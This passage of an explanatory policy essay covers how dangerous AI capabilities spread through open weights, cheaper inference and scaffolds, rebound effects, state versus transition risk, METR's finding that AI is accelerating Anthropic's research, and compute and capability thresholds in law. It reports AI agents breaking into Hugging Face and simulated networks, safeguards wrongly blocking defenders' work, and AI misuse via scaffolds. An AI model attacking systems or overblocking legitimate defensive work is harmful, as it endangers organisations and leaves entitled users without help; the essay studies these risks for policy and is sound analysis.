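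Tests of older open models may overstate how quickly the most dangerous skills will spread. AISI cautions that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will make the same sudden jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

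Developers can also try to publish a model without its most dangerous skills. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed data related to hacking from the model's training data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with that data. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the results, and the filtered model still did better than its predecessor. Filtering slowed the spread of hacking skill but did not stop it. Filtering is also voluntary, and a buyer who has the model's parameters could try to train the missing skill back in.

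A developer cannot recall a model's parameters after publishing them. Theft of parameters from a closed developer also shortens the head start, and may do so before the developer has warned anyone.

The leader can also lose its advantage when performance reaches a ceiling. A program that recognises a fixed list of spoken commands gains nothing from better recognition of rare words, so extra spending stops helping and followers catch up. If a dangerous ability has such a ceiling, defenders will eventually have no better model than attackers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a rich defender could still run many more copies of the same model, which might be enough to search every program for flaws before attackers do.

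More copies would help less in areas where attack is inherently easier than defence. Even an excellent model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. Biology is also an exception to the rule that the biggest spenders encounter each danger first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. A small laboratory could build a specialised tool of that size, and testing the largest general models would not reveal its dangers.

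### Gains that need no new model

Training costs matter less if people can get more out of existing models. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains" and divide the main ones into inference, systems and asset gains. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which would share its safety duties with other companies if governments accepted their argument, but they provide examples that others can check.

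An *inference gain* comes from using more compute when a model runs (inference-time scaling), for example by having it produce many answers and combine the best parts. With one such method, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

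Lower running costs can have much the same effect as a better model. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of tries and each try costs $1. A user with $10 can make ten tries and has a 40% chance of at least one success. If the price falls to 50 cents, the same $10 buys 20 tries and a 64% chance. To do as well at the old price, the model would have to succeed almost twice as often per try. Extra tries help this much only if they are independent and the user can recognise success, which is easier in hacking than in laboratory work.

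The cost of hacking with AI varies widely between models of similar skill. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that Vals, an AI evaluation company, compared an open DeepSeek model with a restricted OpenAI model on simulated break-ins. The DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives at $2 to $3 per attempt, and the OpenAI model achieved 81% at $17 to $46. An attacker could make at least five attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with the OpenAI model. The cost of hacking with the most capable models also falls quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median cost of breaking into one simulated network was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months later.

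A *systems gain* comes from the structure people build around a model, which engineers call a scaffold. It can include tools, detailed instructions or a group of copies of the model that check one another's work. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown flaw in real software. The Chinese state-sponsored group that misused Claude Code in 2025 had also built an elaborate scaffold. Designing a scaffold takes skill, but anybody can copy it once the design is public.

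An *asset gain* comes from combining a model with something its developer never had, such as secret data on pathogens or a government's store of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Few organisations hold such assets, which limits how far the danger spreads but also makes the gain very hard for outsiders to estimate.

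These gains weaken the assumption that a developer can find out what a model can do before releasing it. A developer who tests a model with $100 of computation per task might miss what it can do with $10,000. The developer also can't try every scaffold that users will later invent. A legal threshold based on training compute would miss all three kinds of gain, since none of them requires more training.

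One objection is that the underlying model still sets the limit. Big Sleep and most other famous scaffolds used some of the best models available at the time, and no amount of prompting would have made GPT-2 a competent hacker. Goemans and colleagues accept this, and they expect elaborate scaffolds to add more as models improve, so non-model gains would make a better model more dangerous. But they reply that more people could cause harm even if the most dangerous system stayed the same. The expected-harm sum supports them because it includes everyone's attempts, not just those of the person with the best model.

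### When lower prices lead to more use

People usually use a model more when it becomes cheaper, so society saves less than it would if usage stayed the same. Economists call this increase in use the *rebound effect*. If a task takes half the electricity it used to, a company that does the same number of tasks will halve its electricity bill. If it does 50% more tasks, the bill will fall by only a quarter, so the rebound will cancel half the saving. If it does three times as many, it will use 50% more electricity than before. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this last outcome in 1865, after more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

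Data centres provide the best measurements for computing, and they show efficiency almost keeping up with demand until about 2018, but not since. The energy researcher Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that computing in the world's data centres had grown about 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that American data centres used 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 and 176 in 2023, when they accounted for 4.4% of the country's electricity use. Servers with AI chips were a large part of the increase. More recently, Google reported that the energy needed for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant had fallen 33-fold in a year, but its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023.

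Higher electricity use doesn't prove that efficiency caused the increase. People also use AI more because it can do more, and some of them would have done so at the old price. Measuring the rebound would require knowing how much they would have used if prices had not fallen. The figures do show that use can grow rapidly even as efficiency improves greatly, so an efficient technology won't necessarily have a small footprint.

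Electricity use is also a poor measure of danger, because the same terawatt-hour could be used to translate documents or to attack hospitals. The risk of accidents depends on the number of tasks in which a failure could do damage. If the price of running an agent falls to a tenth and companies give it ten times as many tasks, they spend the same amount but have ten times as many failures, assuming the failure rate stays the same.

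For misuse, the size of the rebound depends on whether cost was holding attackers back. A state agency that can afford skilled hackers gains little from saving $15 on an attempt, but a fraudster who sends a million messages to get a handful of replies may profit only if each message costs almost nothing. Cheap models should therefore add most to crimes that rely on many attempts, few of which succeed. They should add less to biological attacks, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and the price of a chatbot is a trivial part of the expense.

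### Whether to restrict efficiency research

If efficiency spreads dangerous capabilities, governments could try to slow efficiency research. MIRI's researchers proposed this in November 2025 in a draft international agreement to prevent superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². It would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because a limit on computation gets weaker as each operation achieves more.

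The earlier formula gives an estimate of how quickly that could happen. Suppose a forbidden capability takes 10²⁶ operations with today's methods, a hundred times the limit of 10²⁴. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then in 4.2 years a developer could reach it without breaking the limit. At MIRI's much wider range of twofold to 200-fold a year, this could take anywhere from six and a half years to ten months, if such a pace lasted. A government could keep lowering the limit to compensate, but after three years of threefold progress it would have to be about 4 × 10²². A limit that low would affect many more universities and small companies. MIRI would rather keep the limit where it is and slow research into better algorithms.

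No fixed limit on compute can last while methods keep improving, but how soon it would fail is less certain. The highest estimates are for catching up with existing models. If a ban stopped anyone from building superintelligence, there would be no finished example to copy, and progress towards it might be much slower. Researchers also need chips to test new methods, so strict limits on chips would slow efficiency research even without a separate rule on that research. The estimates are more relevant to a government that wants to keep an existing dangerous model from spreading, but published weights already spread such models faster than cheaper training does.

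Restricting efficiency would also hurt people who cannot afford the best systems, which a ban on the very largest models would not. A clinic in a poor country might be able to afford a model that costs a few cents per patient but not one that costs several dollars. AISI points out that users can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change. On tasks that both models solved every time in AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A rule that prevented such savings would have hurt far more legitimate users than attackers.

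Some of those users are defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so it used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Lower prices also make monitoring more affordable. If prices fell tenfold, a developer that can now pay for a second model to review one agent session in ten could review every session on the same budget, as long as the number of sessions didn't rise.

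Whether defenders gain more than attackers is disputed. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The slow patching of open-source software supports his view, at least for now. But he proposes that developers not publish dangerous capabilities, and they could do this and still pursue research that makes harmless models cheaper.

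Supporters of cheap AI also worry that if only a few companies could afford capable models, those companies could decide who used them and on what terms. In a July 2026 letter quoted by CBS News, more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that these models broaden defensive capability. The signatories included Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, which are established companies that sell products to people who run open models.

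Efficiency may spread power less than some suggest. Pilz and colleagues argue that it also improves the leading developers' own models (the performance effect), so these developers can stay ahead while everyone else catches up with the leaders' older models. The market for hosted models is consistent with this. Tom's Hardware reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were open-weight in August 2026. Yet companies with closed models took 96% of model revenue there between May and September 2025. The figures cover different periods, but they suggest that cheap models can be widely used without earning much of the revenue.

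The most practical difficulty is enforcement. Chips are physical objects that come from a small number of factories, and a large data centre is hard to hide. A better training method is an idea, which a researcher can write on a page or take to a new employer. Developers may evade even limits on computation. MIRI published a post in April 2026 on how inspectors might catch developers who secretly spread a training run across many sites during a pause. A ban on ideas would need more intrusive inspection than that, and officials would have to decide which ideas it covered. A faster way to multiply matrices, for instance, would help train a language model, a weather model and a program that reads medical scans.

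Companies already restrict the spread of efficient methods for commercial reasons. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. This secrecy slows followers without any new law. It also makes it harder for governments to know how much a given number of chips can achieve, which they would need to know to set a limit.

Pilz and colleagues consider a narrower measure, a moratorium on specific areas of research where the danger would be intolerable. They doubt that even global coordination and strict oversight of compute could fully control the spread. A narrow moratorium would still be easier to enforce than MIRI's, because officials could describe what it covered and it would affect fewer people. It would make most sense for tools that could help design a pathogen, because a specialised model needs little compute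 and a few extra months would not be enough to develop a vaccine.

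## Whether faster progress adds risk or only brings it forward

Slowing AI research by a few months has drawbacks, and whether it improves safety depends on the kind of risk. If reaching a certain capability carries a fixed danger, reaching it in 2030 instead of 2028 only delays that danger. Faster progress adds risk if haste makes reaching the capability more dangerous, for example by leaving defenders less time to prepare. It can also reduce risk if better technology would end a danger people already face.

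### State risk and transition risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A *state risk* builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. For example, each year without a defence against asteroids adds a little to the total risk of a strike. A *step risk*, or transition risk, comes from going through a change and disappears once the change is complete. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

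Suppose, with invented numbers, that nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, and that advanced AI would put an end to them. Over 40 years of waiting, the risk adds up to 18.2%. Over 20 years it is 9.5%. But the transition to advanced AI is itself risky, and adds 5% if people take the full 40 years. The slow route then has a total risk of 22.3%. The fast route is safer only if its transition risk *x* satisfies

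*0.995²⁰ × (1 − x) > 0.995⁴⁰ × 0.95*

which means that *x* must stay below about 14%.

That allows the fast transition to be much riskier than the slow one, but only because the yearly risk is so high. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that engineered pandemics had a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century, which is about 0.034% a year. If that were the only danger AI removed, the fast transition's risk would have to stay below 5.6%, barely more than the slow one's. AI might also make engineered pandemics more likely before it makes them less likely.

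The effect of speed on a given stretch of progress depends on how the yearly risk responds to it:

| If progress goes twice as fast, the yearly risk | Total risk over the same progress |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | Halves |
| Doubles | Stays the same, but comes sooner |
| Quadruples | Doubles |

Software repair shows how the yearly risk could more than double. If each new generation of models exposes a batch of flaws that takes a year to repair, and five generations arrive a year apart, each batch stays open for one year, for a total of five batch-years of exposure. If the generations arrive every six months and people repair the batches in parallel, the total is still five. But if one team has to finish each batch before starting the next, the last batch stays open for three years and the total rises to ten. Open-source maintainers look more like the single team, because they have patched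 flaws far more slowly than Anthropic reported them.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give several other reasons speed might add risk. Legislatures and regulators may fall behind. Workers would have less time to change jobs, and developers would have less time to build safeguards against misaligned models. A company with a small technical lead could gain much more power over its rivals.

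### Two economic models of speed

The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. In their main model, the yearly risk depends on the level of technology and on how much consumption society gives up for safety. With faster progress, society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. People also become richer sooner. Richer people get less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk rises at first and later falls, and faster growth brings the safer period forward.

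Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model gives a good reason to doubt that halting technological progress is safe. If the risk of existential catastrophe stays at 0.5% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is below 1%. But the model assumes that society chooses its safety spending well, and they accept that bad enough policy, or enough risk from acceleration itself, would reverse the result. The model also covers technology as a whole, including protective technology. Faster progress in AI alone could raise the danger years before vaccines or software fixes caught up.

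Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, considers in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how long people should use a technology that makes them rich and might kill them all. In his simplest example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and both effects stop when people stop using it. People should continue as long as

*value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk*

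The right-hand side is 10, and Jones puts the left-hand side at about 6 today. The left-hand side rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Under one standard assumption (logarithmic utility), they should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, they should stop after about four and a half years, having become 57% richer and run a 4% risk of extinction.

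Jones treats the danger as a state risk, so his model can also show how faster progress affects it. If AI doubled both yearly growth, to 20%, and yearly risk, to 2%, the ratio of growth to risk would still be 10. People would stop using AI at the same level of wealth, after running the same total risk in half the time. If doubling growth quadrupled the yearly risk, the ratio would fall to 5, and they should not use AI at all.

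Neither model can tell us how the danger from AI responds to speed, because its designers have to assume the answer.

### Overhang and steady releases

Some people who take the danger seriously have argued against slowing down because of *overhang*, unused potential that could later produce a sudden jump in capability. OpenAI's essay on artificial general intelligence, *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), made this argument. It said the safest combination was to start early and progress slowly, partly because this would leave fewer spare chips for a sudden jump. It also argued that releasing steadily better models gives institutions time to adapt.

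In July 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that publishing what language models can and cannot do would reduce risk overall, even if it attracted investment. He reasoned that if developers neglected AI agents while the underlying models improved, somebody would eventually close the gap quickly. He also preferred agents that reason in written steps, because people can read the steps.

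Figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate of the size of a hardware overhang. The world's supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, and a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If all developers stopped training for two years while factories kept making chips, they would restart with about 11 times the computing power. Using all of it could produce a jump of about 16 points. Ordinary progress, at 14 points a year, would have added 28 points over the same two years. The pause would therefore still have delayed AI by most of a year, but more than a year's progress would arrive almost at once when training resumed.

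The jump would be larger if researchers kept improving their methods during the pause, and smaller if the pause also discouraged people from buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues think even small obstacles to releasing models would slow the growth of revenue and therefore of computing power. A pause that covered chip factories would leave little hardware overhang. OpenAI's conduct weakened its argument, since the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that Sam Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production.

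Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argued for slowing down in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea with little thought, although societies had held back other technologies with clear attractions, such as human cloning. She also questioned the assumption that developers are in an arms race. She argued that if an unsafe AI would kill everyone, including its builders, nobody gains by building it first, and a country might do better to persuade its rivals of the danger. However, human cloning never offered profits close to those expected from AI, so its history is weak evidence that restraint on AI would last.

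There is some evidence that steady releases and visible failures prompt people to prepare. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports that documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and that growth picked up after the Hugging Face break-in. But releases don't help outsiders adapt to models that companies haven't released, and by November Anthropic had trained several stronger models that it had not released.

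### Anthropic's pace of progress

In recursive self-improvement, each gain in capability makes the next one come sooner. Some researchers use the term only for AI that builds its successors without human help, but AI can speed up research well before it can do that. Four METR researchers spent about 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating whether AI was already speeding up research. They saw data on training and on unreleased models, interviewed staff, and published their findings on 5 November 2026.

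METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's range for the overall speedup was wider, from 1.3 to 3 times.

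METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. On a simple reading, without that help Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. People still ran the research and mostly used AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

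Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions. He agrees with many of the conclusions but says that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers a road map. His position is compatible with Christiano's case for openness, which concerned what models can do more than how to build them. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report some disagreement within METR's own team.

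METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but it needs their permission to do this kind of work. Mother Jones reports that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy to require a researcher in that position to withdraw.

In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a small staff survey was weak evidence and the argument overlooked large speed-ups short of full automation. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

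The measurement has weaknesses even if METR's judgement is sound. METR notes that the index uses tasks with easily checked answers, on which models may improve faster than on messier work. It also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. It adds that its figure could prove too low as a guide to the future if AI takes over more of the research.

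### OpenAI's smaller increase

OpenAI published figures on a similar measure about two weeks later. According to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, an increase well below METR's lowest estimate for Anthropic.

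Some of the difference may come from the baselines. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while OpenAI's baseline is a period when the whole field had already sped up. A rate of 16.4 points a year would be double the roughly 8 points a year that Epoch AI measured before April 2024. But most of METR's baseline also falls after April 2024, so the choice of period probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and Anthropic may have accelerated more.

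OpenAI's researchers were using AI heavily. From March to October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

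These figures are weaker evidence of faster progress than they appear. Researchers may have learned to give agents the tasks they do well, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved. The agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of assignments to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more research activity does not by itself show that science is advancing faster. Most of the key ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra still came from people, though some who worked on its initial training said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

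A worker can become much faster without the company speeding up nearly as much, because the rest of the work still takes time. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *m* times as fast and changes nothing else, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

*1 / (1 − f + f/m)*

In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that their newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. But if AI did make 52% of the work 12 times as fast, and researchers still had to wait as long as before for experiments and decisions, the work as a whole would go about 1.9 times as fast, which matches METR's central figure. If AI did that 52% instantly, the overall speedup would still be only 2.1 times. For research to go much faster than that, AI would have to take over some of the other 48%.

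### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep accelerating with no further growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It happens in their model if

*return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1*

The first term compares the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the term is about 1. The third term is about 6.5, the slope of a line fitted to models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of their training compute. The second term must therefore exceed about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

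Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in early 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain from using a newer model, Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that gain comes to 9% per point, though the researchers think the engineers overestimated it. Multiplying the three terms then gives about 0.56, which is not enough for the process to sustain itself.

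This does not conflict with METR's finding. A feedback loop too weak to run on its own can still speed up progress while companies keep adding chips and researchers. The estimate is also an average over a long period, and Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues expect the effect of each point to grow. In October, Anthropic's staff reported a productivity gain twice as large as the one they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those reports accurately measured research productivity, and the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5, the effect of each point would pass the 15% threshold. But people tend to overrate such gains, and engineering is only part of research.

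Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could stop. If the code for running a model uses a chip at 50% of its potential, an AI can at most double the speed before that source of progress runs out. New methods may need larger training runs to work, and more researchers, human or AI, may need more chips for their experiments. AI might also get much better at problems with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics, without gaining the judgement to choose promising research. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the investigation and was not confident in that conclusion.

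Some observers drew much stronger conclusions. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, as now expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR is right, Greenblatt underestimated the pace, though Anthropic has probably not reached the threefold speed-up for which he estimated a 0.25% unmitigated risk of takeover.

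### Time for safety work

Faster progress shortens the time before each new capability arrives, but safety research can speed up too, so the amount of safety work done per step of progress depends on both rates. If OpenAI did 77% more safety work in September than in January and its models improved twice as fast, it would be doing about 11% less safety work per step than in January. If its models instead improved 17% faster, the acceleration in OpenAI's own figures, it would be doing about 51% more.

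More weeks of work may not produce proportionally more safety, particularly if the problems are also getting harder. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. AI agents could do more of the safety research, but Greenblatt's experience suggests they are least reliable on work that is hard to check.

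Preparation is less likely to speed up outside AI labs. Hospitals don't install security patches faster just because AI companies train models faster, and legislatures still need months to pass a law. This is the best reason to think that faster progress adds to the risk of misuse as well as bringing it forward. For misalignment, the answer depends more on whether researchers can use each new model to make the next one safer.

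### Calls for a slower pace

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter collected over 30,000 signatures, but no leading developer announced a pause.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei changed his position on slowing AI development in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he called a substantial slowdown untenable because other companies would carry on, and so would authoritarian countries if democracies stopped. He wanted to gain time by denying those countries chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he urged the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating across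 the industry and eventually cooperating between countries.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the September call, according to The Indian Express, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed. METR was inside Anthropic when Amodei published the essay, and found that the company's own progress had roughly doubled. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, so its support for the call is weak evidence that it will slow down.

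The most common objection to slowing down is that China might not. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs, a four-month lead, at the short end of the 2026 estimates for open-weight models, would disappear in eight months. It might last somewhat longer in practice because the Chinese companies would have less to copy. But a long slowdown confined to the United States would change who reaches dangerous capabilities first, and might hardly delay their arrival.

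A slowdown also postpones the benefits, and opinions about how much that matters depend partly on whose lives count. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.75% of the world's population. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and thinks that advanced AI would soon prevent nearly all deaths, should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. That is 60 times the threshold in the earlier example, where a year's delay cost a million lives. In Jones's model, people likewise accept much more risk if AI also helps them live longer. But in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted future generations and calculated that, on a utilitarian view, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

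Enforcement is difficult partly because the public sees only the models that companies release. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7-fold speed-up Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. A company could therefore appear to slow down by spacing out its releases while its internal research accelerated. Inspectors would need access to unreleased models, and publishing their findings could help other developers go faster, as McCandlish's defence of the redactions suggests.

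Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The cancellations show that people can slow AI, but they were responses to local politics rather than to any estimate of risk, and a developer can build elsewhere.

When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, about 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current pace and 38% chose faster progress. Yet 70% wanted society to give safety research higher priority than it had. Most evidently didn't see the need for more safety work as a reason to slow down, though they answered before AI had measurably begun to speed up its own development.

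## How policy can tell a capability gain from a rise in risk

A government that wants AI developers to slow down or add safeguards has to decide what should trigger the requirement. Nobody can measure a model's risk directly, so laws and company policies use substitutes, such as the amount of computation used in training or the results of tests for dangerous skills. Any substitute can lead officials to burden a model that endangers nobody or to overlook a change that makes harm more likely.

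### Training compute

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. Regulators presume that a model poses such risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add a model trained with fewer operations on other grounds, such as how many people use it. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

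The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Amendments that year postponed many rules on high-risk uses of AI, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that they did not delay the systemic-risk duties.

Compute is a convenient trigger for regulation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and careless testing cannot lower the figure. But better algorithms make the EU's compute threshold less effective, as they would MIRI's proposed one. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, would take about 9 × 10²³ by December 2026. An equally capable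 model trained then would fall below the EU's threshold, so regulators would no longer presume that it posed a systemic risk.

A fixed limit also covers more unremarkable models each year as developers spend more on training. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above the limit of 10²⁵ operations, yet anyone can now download more capable models. The Commission can adjust the limit as algorithms and chips improve. Lowering it would catch more of the efficient models but also more harmless ones, and raising it would catch fewer of both. The limit is therefore better for choosing which models to examine than for judging how dangerous they are.

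### Capability thresholds

Companies rely more on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, sets two capability levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model would reach High if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without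 human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help better-resourced groups create novel weapons that might do far more damage.

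These definitions track risk more closely than a count of operations does, because they name a threat and often an attacker. They also depend on how much harm is required. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would count under the law but fall short of OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, however, applies the company's practices to the models the law covers.

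Testers may also be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The laboratory trial with beginners, for example, was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Adding protections when in doubt may treat a harmless gain as a risk, but the mistake matters little if the protections rarely block legitimate work.

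A larger problem is that a model's capability depends on who is using it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what someone with given resources could do with a model in a given time. For example, developers might test what a criminal group could do with $10,000 and one month. By that standard, a price cut could push an unchanged model over a threshold.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, proposes concentrating regulation on abilities that create new threats, such as biological weapons in the hands of groups that could not otherwise make them. He would leave "boring AI", such as scheduling software and tutoring programs, to existing law. He concedes that some cases are hard to classify. A program that infers from someone's shopping that they are pregnant might be a new threat to privacy or a stronger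 form of an old one.

Frazier's test would protect many harmless gains, but it could miss large harms of a familiar kind. If fraud costs victims $10 billion a year and cheap AI doubles the number of successful frauds, victims lose another $10 billion even though no criminal has learned to do anything new.

### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure what a model adds in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wrote it for open-weight models, but it can apply to any release. An analyst works through six steps:

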